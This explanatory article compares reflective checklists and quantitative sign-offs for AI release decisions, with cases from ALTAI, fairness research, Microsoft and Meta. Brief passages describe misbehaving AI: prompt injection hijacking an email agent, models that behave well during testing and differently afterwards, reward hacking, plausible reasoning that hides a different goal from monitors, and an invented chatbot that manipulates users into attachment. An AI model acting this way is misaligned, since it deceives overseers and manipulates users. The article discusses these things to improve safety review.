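# Reflective checklists before AI release, compared with quantitative safety sign-off

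## What are reflective checklists and quantitative safety sign-offs?

A reflective checklist is a set of open questions that a team must discuss and answer, usually in writing, before it releases an AI product. The answers record the team's reasons. A quantitative safety sign-off is approval to release that depends on test scores meeting limits the developer fixed in advance. Companies use both to decide whether a system such as a chatbot or a hiring tool is safe enough to release to the public.

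"Reflective checklist" is a descriptive label for a family of tools (question lists, impact assessments, structured team reviews). It is not an established standard and has no agreed list of questions.

### Tests, limits and gates

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), distinguishes capability evaluations from propensity evaluations. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs certain tasks, while propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing scam email but refuse nearly every time. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that developers and regulators use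 capability evaluations to determine whether a system is safe to deploy.

A benchmark is a standard, scored evaluation that gives every model the same tasks and marks them the same way, so that people can compare the results. Software usually does the marking, and that software is often a language model (a program trained on text, of the kind behind current chatbots). This makes benchmarks easy to repeat, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and so towards stand-ins for what they wanted to know. NIST, the US standards agency, concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on its draft guidance, that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. Benchmarks can also become saturated over time, which means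 that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart or rules anything out.

Some tests produce no benchmark score. In expert testing, people who know the intended behaviour use a model freely before release; OpenAI also calls this a "vibe check". In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the developer compares how the two groups respond.

A score becomes part of a sign-off only when someone sets a limit for it. Such a limit may be called a threshold, but AI developers also use "capability threshold" to mean a level of dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with building a biological weapon, at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Crossing a capability threshold means the model has become capable enough that the old precautions no longer suffice, not that it has failed a test in the ordinary sense. A release gate is a point in development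 that a system may not pass until it meets named conditions or named people approve. A gate can be purely numerical or consist of one executive's signature.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's periodic risk reports assess the overall risk from its models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An impact assessment is a written account of who a system may affect, how, and what the developer will do about it. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by AI HLEG, an expert group that the European Commission set up, recommends an impact assessment focused on fundamental rights and gives sample questions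 on discrimination, children, personal data and free expression.

### Checklists that confirm and checklists that prompt

Most people think of a checklist as a memory aid that keeps a pilot or surgeon from skipping a step they already know. Many early AI ethics checklists followed this pattern. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) found that most of them consisted of yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a process for classifying risks. Such items suit steps whose value nobody disputes, but fairness is disputed, and there may be no agreed technical steps for a team to confirm. Madaio and colleagues looked instead to structural engineering, where checklists are used to make sure that the people involved have met and discussed risks, many of which nobody can name in advance.

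Madaio et al. designed their *AI Fairness Checklist* with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Some participants feared that it would contain numerical targets, which one of them called "easy to game". The finished checklist has no such targets. Its items instruct teams to "envision" and "scrutinize", and Madaio et al. suggest taking up the earliest ones at moments like a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the reasons. But teams must still define their own fairness criteria, including how much deviation they will accept, and assess the system against them. They must also test with users even when the system meets the criteria, because users may reveal harms that the criteria did not cover. A team can therefore use a reflective checklist to set its numerical limits.

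*Of Oaths and Checklists* (Patil, Mason and Loukides, 2018), an essay published by O'Reilly, criticises a British government workbook with 46 open questions that called for substantive answers. It argues that handing developers such a form is an effective way to ensure that ethical thought does not happen. It proposes 13 short items instead, most of them of the "have we done this?" type, which are hard to evade. The essay admits that a team can tick a box after a poor analysis, but notes that the team has at least gone on record. This is a good argument against long forms, but a much weaker one against three or four open questions that a team answers properly.

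The grammatical form of a checklist item is a poor guide to its use. AI HLEG wrote ALTAI's questions to encourage "thoughtful reflection" and explicitly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with them is compliant, even though most are yes-or-no questions and the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page presents ALTAI as a checklist. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical principles, takes ALTAI as inspiration for questionnaires that do audit compliance. A better test of whether a checklist is reflective is whether the team has to write down an answer that someone else could dispute.

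Lists of ethics questions for data and AI teams spread from about 2018 to 2020, though the US National Academies point to an ethical checklist for data science from September 2015. The essay by Patil and colleagues appeared in July 2018. It heavily inspired Deon, a tool that writes a set of ethics questions into a project's files (DrivenData, *An ethics checklist for data scientists*), which was public by that October (Boing Boing, *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers*, 2018). Specialised lists followed, such as *Canada Protocol* (Mörch, Gupta and Mishara, 2019), whose first version had 44 items for AI in suicide prevention and mental health. ALTAI and the fairness checklist both date from 2020. Checklists remained a small part of the field. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) sorted 121 attempts to put AI principles into practice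 and counted 6 checklists, compared with 28 pieces of software and 26 sets of guidelines. Safety frameworks for frontier models, the most capable models of their day, followed from 2023, beginning with Anthropic's that September.

### A companion chatbot before launch

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot for adults who live alone. The example and its figures are invented. The company first runs a quantitative sign-off, with three tests and a limit for each.

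| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions in reply to 2,000 harmful requests | at most 1% | 0.4% (8 replies) |
| Crisis helpline offered in reply to 500 messages hinting at self-harm | at least 98% | 98.8% (494 replies) |
| Factual errors in reply to 1,000 health questions | at most 3% | 2.1% (21 replies) |

The rule is that the chatbot launches if all three results fall within their limits. They do, so it launches.

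One weakness of a quantitative sign-off is that the test result is only an estimate. A result of 494 out of 500 has a 95% confidence interval of about 97.4% to 99.4%, so the true rate could be below the company's 98% limit. If 10,000 such messages arrive each month, that range means roughly 60 to 260 of them would be answered without a helpline. A larger test would narrow the range, but the choice of 98% rather than 99.5% would still rest on someone's judgement.

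The bigger weakness is that the company left out long-term use. All three tests use single messages, but people will talk to this product every night for months. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently use emotional language and simulated vulnerability, which encourages attachment that companies can then exploit. Evaluators use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. The helpline test may be a good measure of crisis responses, but nobody offered it as a measure of unhealthy attachment, and it is worthless for that purpose.

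Now suppose that the same team fills in a reflective checklist with three questions, the first of them close to one in ALTAI.

1. *Could users become attached to the chatbot in a way that harms them?* The team writes: "Yes. When a user says goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely. We kept that line because it made conversations longer. We will remove it."
2. *Who might use this, other than the people we built it for?* "Teenagers. We ask for a date of birth and do not check it. We accept this for launch because we advertise only to adults."
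3. *What happens to users if we change or close the service?* "We have no plan. The head of support will write one."

The first answer reveals a design choice that none of the three tests covered. In the second, the team identifies a risk clearly and then excuses it in one sentence. The third contains a promise with no date. Discussion depends on the candour and knowledge of the participants, and the team could not have learned from discussion alone that the chatbot fails to offer a helpline in 6 cases out of 500, or whether those six have something in common, such as slang or a second language.

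A fourth test, for attachment, might not have made the questions unnecessary, because someone has to decide what a number is evidence of before setting a limit on it. A training exercise by Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, illustrates this with NeverAlone, a fictional AI companion for families. In its imaginary pilot, engagement rose by 42% when the chatbot avoided disagreement, and in 40% of cases children preferred to take their worries to it before talking to a parent. A sales team could present both figures as good news, while a reviewer could cite them as evidence of flattery and dependence.

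### Noticing, weighing and deciding

A pre-release procedure can help people notice a problem, make them weigh it against their other goals, and determine whether the product is released. Arguments about checklists and scores often go wrong because one side is talking about noticing problems and the other is talking about deciding whether to release.

Questions are well suited to helping people notice problems. Prégent and Grinbaum built their checklist for that purpose alone, and deliberately left it incomplete so that users would add to it. Who answers the questions matters a great deal. In Prégent and Grinbaum's training sessions, people with a legal background went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Tests also help people notice problems when a score is worse than anyone expected, but only in areas that somebody thought to test.

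A written answer is most useful when a team has to weigh one consideration against another. The chatbot team had to weigh longer conversations against a manipulative line of text, and write down its reason so that a colleague could object. A team with a passing score doesn't have to do this at release, because it did its weighing earlier, when it picked the limit. The score doesn't show whether the team picked that limit carefully or in five minutes.

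Under a quantitative safety sign-off, a result outside the limit blocks the release unless someone overrules the rule, which others can see. No answer on a reflective checklist blocks a release by itself. Even "We have no plan" doesn't count as a failure, because nobody defined a passing answer. The answers can stop a launch only if someone reads them who has the authority to hold it because of them.

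One practitioner who worked with Madaio and colleagues said that they could write a list of questions and publicise it, but could not enforce it on an organisation of a thousand people and could only hope that leadership would. Another said that for a while teams would not block shipping over an accessibility problem (one that affects whether people with disabilities can use a product), "and now they definitely block shipping". Madaio et al. tie items in their fairness checklist to go/no-go discussions and ship reviews, and tell teams to escalate some harms to leadership. But if a team cannot fix a harm before launch, the instruction is to "consider aborting deployment", which does not require the team to stop the release.

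At the chatbot company, the answer about teenagers could go to a safety lead who can hold the launch until an age check works. If the same answer were only filed in a folder, the checklist would have no part in the launch decision.

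## What do reflective checklists ask that benchmark scores do not show?

Reflective checklists mostly cover matters outside the model that benchmark scores leave out: why a team is building a product, who it will affect, how people might abuse it or come to depend on it, and what the team will do when something goes wrong. Teams could turn many of these questions into measurements, but usually only after making a decision that measurement cannot settle. The checklists also barely cover dangerous capabilities or models that deceive their testers, which is a serious gap.

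### The checklists

The shortest checklist is *Consequence Scanning*, a workshop from the British think tank Doteveryone. It has three questions: what a product's intended and unintended consequences are, which positive ones the team wants to focus on, and which ones it wants to mitigate. ALTAI has more than a hundred questions, which AI HLEG grouped under seven requirements such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. Prégent and Grinbaum cut these to three items per requirement and added a portfolio of practical measures. The fairness checklist by Madaio et al., which Microsoft publishes, covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch.

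Other lists are for particular users. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is for healthcare organisations and the companies that develop AI for them. Its second checkpoint, between a pilot and full deployment, has 56 criteria. *Rethinking AI Evaluation through TEACH-AI* (Ding and Magerko, 2025) proposes a one-page list for AI assistants in education, though the list is still mostly conceptual. The *Principles in Action Playbook*, from Canada's Vector Institute, includes a worksheet for product teams about to launch. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) has ten questions for organisations that want to deploy AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) assesses the institution that will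 receive an AI system rather than the system.

These checklists also cover measurement. Madaio et al. tell teams to take part in public benchmarks at launch. AI HLEG asks whether the team has metrics for its definition of fairness, and the Vector Institute asks whether the model has met its performance targets before a full launch. But in a footnote to ALTAI, AI HLEG warns that performance metrics "are an abstraction of the actual system behavior". The Coalition for Health AI wants hospitals to quantify clinical outcomes as well as the model's performance. A model could predict asthma attacks accurately without reducing children's emergency room visits if nobody acts on the predictions.

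### What a team could measure

The questions fall into eight subjects. Most of the measurements in this table are illustrations, since the lists rarely specify one.

| Subject | Sample question | What a team could measure | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Madaio et al.: "whether the system should exist" | Results with and without the system, in a trial | Whether the benefits justify the harms |
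| People affected | Coalition for Health AI: "Who or what may be impacted unexpectedly/unintentionally" | Errors and outcomes for each group | Which groups to look at |
| Misuse | Prégent and Grinbaum: "Could the AI system be misused" | Share of attempted misuses that succeed | Which misuses to try, and how many successes are too many |
| Dependence over time | AI HLEG: "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" | How well people work without the system after months of using it | How much loss of skill to accept |
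| Failure | Vector Institute: "Do users have a way to manually complete their tasks" if the system fails? | Share of users who finish the task by hand in a drill | Which failures to rehearse |
| Switching off | Huo and colleagues: "Have you established human oversight and rollback procedures?" | Minutes from first alarm to shutdown in a drill | Who has the authority |
| Withdrawal | Coalition for Health AI: should the system "continue operating, undergo refinement, or be discontinued"? | Number and severity of incidents | How many incidents are enough |
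| The receiving institution | Legara and colleagues: "is this institution ready to deploy this system at this scope?" | Trained staff, months of funding, approvals obtained | Which gaps should block the release |

Nearly all of these subjects can be measured, but doing so usually requires real users, a rehearsal or several months. A standard benchmark has only a model and a set of tasks.

### Purpose and the people affected

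A team can discuss whether to build something long before there is a model to test. Doteveryone recommends holding a workshop when a product is first conceived. Madaio et al. ask teams to consider whether the system needs AI at all and who will gain or lose power because of it. They also ask which expected benefits the team would sacrifice to reduce harm. No test can answer that last question, because the answer depends on how much the team values each benefit.

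Some questions about purpose are easier to test. The Coalition for Health AI asks whether a model's benefits, risks and costs are better than those of the existing standard of care, which a hospital can test in a trial. But if the model shortens the average wait and misses more cases among older patients, someone still has to decide whether to use it. ALTAI doesn't ask whether to build the system. AI HLEG comes closest in its definition of "human-in-command" oversight, which includes the ability to decide not to use AI in a particular situation.

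Questions about who is affected help a team break down its test results. A benchmark can report separate scores for different groups of users, but only if someone has chosen the groups and the data identifies them. The Coalition for Health AI asks teams to list who a system affects directly, who it affects downstream, and who it might affect by accident. Its examples include patients who don't speak English and newly acquired hospitals with a different records system. The people filling in the form then rate eight kinds of impact on patients, such as access to care and financial cost, by picking from options like "Minor Impact" and "Major Impact". These ratings are their estimates, not measurements.

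In the coalition's worked example, a tool predicts children's risk of an asthma attack. The person reporting the evidence writes that emergency admissions fell overall, but that Black patients had more admissions after discharge than the majority group at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the fairness criterion as only partly met and asks which threshold the team selected, and why. This exchange happened only because somebody had measured the disparity and somebody else had to read the answer.

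The lists vary a lot in how seriously they treat consultation. Madaio et al. ask whether any group would prefer that the system not exist, what it would like instead, and why. AI HLEG asks employers to inform and consult workers in advance, but its general question on participation asks only whether the team considered "a mechanism" for including stakeholders. A team that briefly considered one and rejected it could truthfully answer yes. Counting the people consulted wouldn't help much either, since a company can interview forty people and ignore them all. Asking what the team changed in response would be more informative.

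### Misuse and dependence

Questions and tests work best together on misuse. AI HLEG asks about malicious use in general and about specific attacks, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. It also asks whether the team has had people deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. Madaio et al. ask about "sensitive, premature, dual, or adversarial uses" and whether the team should prohibit any of them. Once a team has a list of misuses, it can attempt each one a few hundred times and count the successes. The count covers only the misuses on the list, though, and the people who built a product are often bad at imagining how a stranger would abuse it.

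The Vector Institute asks whether the company has published terms of use that prohibit violence or harm. Such terms are reasonable to have, but a "yes" shows only that they exist.

Dependence is harder to test before release because it develops with use. AI HLEG covers over-reliance, attachment, addiction, manipulation and loss of skills at work. Over-reliance is the easiest of these to measure early. The Coalition for Health AI asks whether a hospital can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. It suggests checking whether users can detect incorrect outputs.

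A hospital could do this by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones. In an invented example, clinicians accept 30% of the planted errors and make the same mistakes in 12% of similar cases without AI advice. The advice then accounts for 18 percentage points of the errors. Without the comparison, the hospital would blame the AI for mistakes that clinicians make anyway. This test takes days, whereas a test for loss of skill would have to compare clinicians' unaided work before and after months of use. Unless the pilot is very long, the hospital would get the result after the release decision.

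A team also has to decide whether a higher score is better or worse. Ding and Magerko ask whether an educational assistant fosters "emotional connection", which they list with motivation and critical thinking as something to encourage. AI HLEG treats human attachment to an AI system as a risk and asks what the team has done about it. Both views are defensible. A pupil may work harder for a tutor they like, but the companion chatbot from the earlier example, which told users it would be lonely without them, could do very well on the first question and very badly on the second with the same data.

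### Failure, shutdown and withdrawal

A benchmark can estimate how often a system fails, but it doesn't cover what happens after a failure. AI HLEG asks whether the team has tested its fallback plans and has procedures to trigger them. The Coalition for Health AI goes further and asks for records showing that the organisation tested its contingency plan in real-world conditions. It also asks whether staff are trained for a disruption. Huo and colleagues tell organisations to run complete workflows in a copy of the live environment and check the files and database records the agent changed, as well as its final answer. These checks all produce numbers, such as error rates and recovery times, that a team could set limits on.

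Questions about switching off a system concern both equipment and authority. AI HLEG asks whether there is a "stop button", and Prégent and Grinbaum ask whether human supervisors can override the system's outputs. One measure in their portfolio is a preset threshold at which the system stops automatically or calls in a person. Huo and colleagues want organisations to sort an agent's decisions into those a person must review beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards, and those the agent can take alone. A drill can establish how long a shutdown takes, but it is much less informative about whether a junior employee would dare to shut down a profitable product in a real incident with incomplete evidence.

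The checklists are weakest on withdrawal. In the checklist by Madaio et al., the advice to consider aborting appears thirteen times, and "rollback or shutdown" appears three more times for products already in use. Madaio et al. don't specify how much harm should trigger these steps, but ask the team to establish a process for deciding. The Coalition for Health AI also asks for a process, and for protocols to retire a system and bring in a backup after a serious incident.

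This is understandable in a list meant for many different products, because an error rate that is tolerable for film recommendations would be absurd for drug doses. But withdrawal is also the easiest subject on the list to express as a number. A team that writes "we will take the chatbot offline if more than two users in a month report that it encouraged self-harm" has set its own quantitative limit. It is better to set that limit before launch, when nobody has revenue to defend.

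*Consequence scanning* (2023) describes a session in which a British government team considered what would happen when it opened its GOV.UK Forms service to all. The team sorted the outcomes into those it could act on, those it could influence and those it could monitor. This is a sensible way to divide up work, but somebody should also write down what level would prompt action on each monitored outcome, because without that limit, a promise to keep watching can become a way of doing nothing.

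### The institution that receives the system

A model can pass all its tests and still go to an organisation that cannot use it safely. Legara and colleagues describe two projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer those who may need help. The team collected data and began developing the model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer because the team had to negotiate approval and access across many sites.

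The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of early learning problems. Before a wider rollout, internal reviewers wanted several things that a better speech model would not have provided: restrictions on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels, a formal way to refer children for help, and a plan for keeping the project going when the leadership changed.

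Legara and colleagues derive five areas to check from these cases: operations, data, human oversight, funding and law. They point out that many guidelines recommend that a person review an AI system's outputs, but few include a check that qualified reviewers exist and have the authority to override the system. They also found no standard evaluation for whether an institution can pay for maintenance after the pilot ends.

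Many of these items are easy to count, but Legara and colleagues decline to combine them into a score. If the institution has no legal basis for sharing children's data, the release may have to stop, however well funded it is, while a shortage of trained operators might only justify a smaller pilot. An average would hide this difference. The evidence for the framework is thin because it comes from the same two projects that illustrate it, and Legara and colleagues say that independent teams need to try it in other countries and sectors. Their case against a single score doesn't depend on those projects, however, and it applies equally well to safety tests.

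### Vague questions and specific ones

The wording of a question affects how easily a team can get away with an empty answer. Suppose the chatbot company's checklist has this item:

> Is there adequate human oversight of the chatbot?

The team writes, "Yes, our safety team oversees it." This may be true, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. Now suppose the item is:

> Who can take the chatbot offline at 3 a.m. on a Sunday? How long did the shutdown take in the last drill? What would that person need to see before doing it?

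The team might write that the on-call engineer can shut the chatbot down, that a shutdown took eleven minutes on 4 November, and that the engineer needs approval from the head of product. The approval requirement, which the first answer left out, is a problem because the head of product is probably asleep at 3 a.m. and has a reason to keep the chatbot running.

The second question is harder to answer without substance because the answer must include a name, a number and a decision. A team can call almost anything "adequate" without saying something clearly false, but a colleague can check "eleven minutes" by looking up the drill. If there was no drill, the team must run one, admit that there was none, or lie in writing. Most people who would stretch the word "adequate" would be reluctant to invent a drill.

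Some published lists already require more than a yes or no. The Vector Institute follows many of its yes-or-no questions with "How so?", "What does it entail?" or "If not, why not?". Huo and colleagues attach an instruction to every question. For instance, they ask whether an organisation has acceptance criteria, then tell it to cover correctness, safety and compliance, and to frame the criteria around many runs instead of one, because the same agent can succeed one day and fail the next. The Coalition for Health AI's list has a column for evidence beside each criterion, and a second person judges whether the evidence is good enough. Ding and Magerko ask, "Does the AI explain its decisions clearly?", which invites a yes, but then ask how the user would verify the explanation.

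Asking for a number can produce a measure that misses the quality being assessed. For adaptivity, or how well an assistant adjusts to each pupil, Ding and Magerko ask how quickly it provides adaptive feedback and give latency, the delay before a reply, as an example. Latency is easy to measure, but an assistant that instantly sent every pupil the same reply would get an excellent result. A vaguer question, such as "What does the assistant do differently for a pupil who is struggling?", would be better here.

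A specific answer also needs a reader who might object to it. The online version of ALTAI produces recommendations from some answers and lets organisations rate themselves, but the results are confidential to the user, according to the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*. Confidentiality probably makes people more honest, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing a generous self-rating unless the organisation shares the results.

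### Dangerous capabilities and deception

No question in these lists covers whether a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, or whether it might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. A team could raise dangerous capabilities under the broad questions on misuse, and either subject under Doteveryone's heading of unintended consequences. But someone would have to think of it without the prompting that a checklist is mainly meant to provide.

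A few items come close. AI HLEG asks about systems that learn "novel or unusual methods to score well" on their objective function, the quantity that training pushes a system to maximise. For example, a system that earns points for closing customer complaints might learn to close them without solving anything. This is a real form of misbehaviour, but the question applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. Prégent and Grinbaum include a measure against steering users through deception. It protects users from manipulation, but does not protect developers from a model that misleads them about what it can do or intends to do.

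Huo and colleagues (2026) mostly discuss mistakes, such as incoherent reasoning and endless loops, rather than deception, even though they write about agents that act with little supervision. They recommend recording an agent's reasoning steps, tool use and results, and setting up alerts for unusual patterns. This would catch an agent that repeats a failed step or ignores an error message. It would be less reliable against a model that wrote plausible reasoning while pursuing a different goal, because the written reasoning is part of the evidence.

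The gap also affects the questions about shutdown. A stop button is a good safeguard against a system that malfunctions visibly, but it is less useful if the operator must rely on the system's own reports to decide whether to press it.

These omissions are defensible because most of the lists are for teams that build a product on top of a model, often one from another company. A hospital buying a tool to predict asthma attacks, for example, has neither the expertise nor the need to test it for weapons knowledge. Discussion couldn't settle such questions anyway, because they require experiments by people who can run them safely.

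Still, the division of labour works only if somebody checks that the other party did its part. A product team could add the question, "Which tests for dangerous capabilities and deception did the developer run on this version of the model, and what access or tools have we added since?" The team can ask the developer for a factual answer to the first part, but the second part is its own responsibility, since a model that was harmless when it could only write text may not be harmless once it can send emails and run code.

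## How do teams use these checklists, and who can stop a release?

Typically the team that built a product fills in the checklist, people from outside the team read it, and the two groups discuss their concerns. These reviewers can usually advise against a release. Companies differ on whether reviewers can block one, and often the developers or their managers make the final decision.

### A review from start to finish

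The production readiness review is a useful model because it is an ordinary engineering check that doesn't involve ethics. Software companies use it to check whether a new system will cope in production, the live environment that customers use. Google's first book on site reliability engineering (the job of keeping such systems running) describes one version. *Production Readiness Reviews* (Alves, 2025) describes another, based on reviews at several companies.

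A launch, a redesign or a major sales event triggers the review. The development team fills in a single document about how it monitors the system, who gets an alert when something breaks, how the system handles heavy demand, and how it can fail. Two experienced engineers from outside the team then read the answers. Alves prefers outsiders because they are less biased, and prefers two because one may notice what the other missed and a larger group struggles to meet and agree. The team and the reviewers usually meet two to four times and exchange comments in the document between meetings.

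The reviewers finish by listing the risks they found, how serious each one is and what they would do about it. The review ends when they email the outcome to the developers and the developers' managers. The developers generally decide which risks to fix, and the process has no step in which they record why they left a risk alone. On very rare occasions, Alves's reviewers concluded that a system should not go live without a considerable redesign. They took this directly to the team's leadership, whom they had to persuade because they could not block the release themselves.

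In one of Alves's earlier jobs, the reviewers belonged to the team that would handle the system's failures around the clock after launch, which gave them a strong reason to read carefully. Few people who review AI products for social harms have a comparable incentive, because they aren't on call when a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice.

Alves also shows that reviewers learn more from specific questions, but developers take longer to answer them. He writes one question in seven versions. The shortest asks whether the team uses protections such as timeouts, which stop a system from waiting forever for a reply. The longest also asks where the team uses them, how it chose the settings and how it tests them. When reviewers asked about settings, teams very often admitted that they had kept the defaults. But a form full of such questions takes so long that developers resent it, so Alves recommends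 a short form, with reviewers asking for more detail where they suspect trouble. This works only if the reviewers are good enough to know where to look.

A harder problem is that teams may answer less truthfully if the company gives reviewers more power. Alves tells reviewers to make clear that they are not gatekeepers, because a team that feels threatened may hide risks to pass. This matters because the people who fill in the form know the most about the product's faults.

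### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Microsoft sorts its products before people review them. The 2022 version of its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, required teams to write an impact assessment early in development. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the current process for generative AI, in which an employee answers a few factual questions about a product and software then assigns it a set of requirements. Engineers therefore don't have to judge whether the product is ethically risky, and busy engineers would have a strong incentive to say it isn't. The sorting rules are very important, because a product in the wrong category may never reach an expert.

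A product gets a closer "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble

The company's Office of Responsible AI then works with the product team to identify risks and agree on safeguards. Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases from July 2025 to June 2026, nearly a quarter of the approximately 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of them involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems. In the same period, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. That is about ten per working day, which helps explain why it automated the sorting.

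One case was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's work account. Reviewers worried that hidden instructions in material the agent reads could hijack it, so the team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission in the original request. Another was Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. Reviewers worried that users leave out important details. For example, someone with calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which can cause a blood clot. The team designed it to ask follow-up questions, and Microsoft first released it to selected adults in the United States.

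In both cases, by Microsoft's account, the team added safeguards and released the product in stages. But Microsoft chose these examples, and its chapter on releases doesn't give the number of products that reviewers rejected or delayed. Biometric Update's 2023 article *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

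A count of refusals would help, but a count of zero could mean that reviewers never dare to refuse or that teams drop their worst ideas before submitting them. The number of launches that reviewers delayed, and for how long, would be less ambiguous.

Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer jointly lead a Responsible AI Council that sits above the reviewers. Its members are vice presidents from every part of the business, including sales. Reviewers can therefore raise concerns with senior executives, but some of those executives are also responsible for selling products.

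Reviews can also lead to rules, so later teams don't have to repeat the same argument. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour in its conversational products and sets boundaries against emotional entanglement. Under a rule like this, the companion chatbot's statement that it would be lonely would have broken company policy, rather than being left to its makers' taste.

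### Meta's automated reviews

Meta planned to automate much more than the sorting. In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond reported for NPR, from internal documents, that the company intended AI to carry out up to 90% of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the requirements for launch, then confirm for itself that it had met them. The documents showed that Meta was considering automation even for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

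Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for novel and complex issues. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation. According to press reports of an internal memo, it told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for those jobs.

Meta's reply could be true even if the 90% figure is right, because a company of its size makes a huge number of small changes and most are probably harmless. It matters who decides that a change is low-risk, because if the decision depends on the product team's own description, a team in a hurry can describe the change in a way that avoids human review without lying outright.

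In an automated review, a good language model could generate better follow-up questions than a tired reviewer, and it would apply the same rules to everyone. But a team that confirms its own compliance has no human reviewer who can reject an inadequate answer and take the matter to a manager.

### Why people keep quiet

Reviewers can only address concerns that someone raises. Much of what researchers know about how people raise them comes from Madaio and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners and then held 27 workshops. Participants marked up drafts of the fairness checklist and reacted to storyboards of how a company might use it.

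Most of them liked the idea of a checklist, but many worried that they were missing harms because they did not know what to ask. They wanted worked examples, the freedom to adapt the list to their product, and questions timed for when the team was already pausing. Above all, they wanted the list to be official. One explained that when a team runs out of time, it first drops whatever isn't part of the official process. Another imagined a vice president looking at every product manager's fairness rating each quarter, marked green, yellow or red.

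Participants mainly feared that teams would complete the list superficially and believe they had guaranteed fairness. One had seen this with security checklists, where people ticked everything off and assumed they were safe. Another said that product managers' rewards push them to look as if they have done the right thing. This is a problem for the traffic-light idea, because a red rating on a vice president's screen would get attention but would also give the product manager a strong reason to turn it green by whatever means was quickest.

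People who raised concerns also risked their standing with colleagues. With no set time for objections, one participant could object only by being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another worried about becoming known as "the stop-ship person". The same participant had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, which is much easier for senior staff to do.

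Participants hoped that a checklist would make it easier to raise concerns, which is one of the best arguments for having one. If a form asks who might be harmed, the person who answers is doing their job, not making trouble. Accessibility checks already worked this way at one company, where a single person could ask for a review without needing allies. But participants were mostly predicting how a fairness checklist would work, since Madaio and colleagues had not yet piloted theirs with teams.

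Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. In *Power and Play*, they argue that a checklist can make people less willing to raise concerns that aren't on it, because those concerns begin to look irrelevant. They think employees need a broader "license to critique", meaning the freedom to raise problems that no standard anticipated.

The researchers recruited 16 people: three teams from two companies, and a group of activists for comparison. Each group played a card game in which players consider what could go wrong when a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, is paired with a complication, such as a blind user. They then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from discussions at work.

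The company employees described limits on what they could say at work. Engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as an "edge case" that would never happen. One participant said that internal forms had narrow questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic information, and gave less space to its effects on society. Another, whom colleagues had called too negative, saved her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. A woman without an engineering background said she doubted herself when she disagreed with an engineer who had been there for 20 years.

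A manager's presence can also keep people from speaking openly, though not always. One participant was happy to discuss worker exploitation during the game but said she would not do so in front of managers. Members of a team that played with its own manager said they had not held back.

During the game, a card that read "Random Crashes" led one man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never mentioned it before, even though they built physical systems together and often talked about safety. If a form had asked whether they had considered physical safety, the team could have truthfully answered yes without anyone hearing that story.

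People spoke freely partly because nothing depended on what they said. One participant had seen colleagues discuss hypothetical products openly in training and become defensive as soon as the conversation turned to their own. Widder and colleagues therefore doubt that games lead directly to changes in products, though the games may help people find allies. A company could still hold an informal session first and bring the concerns to the formal review, ideally without recording who raised them.

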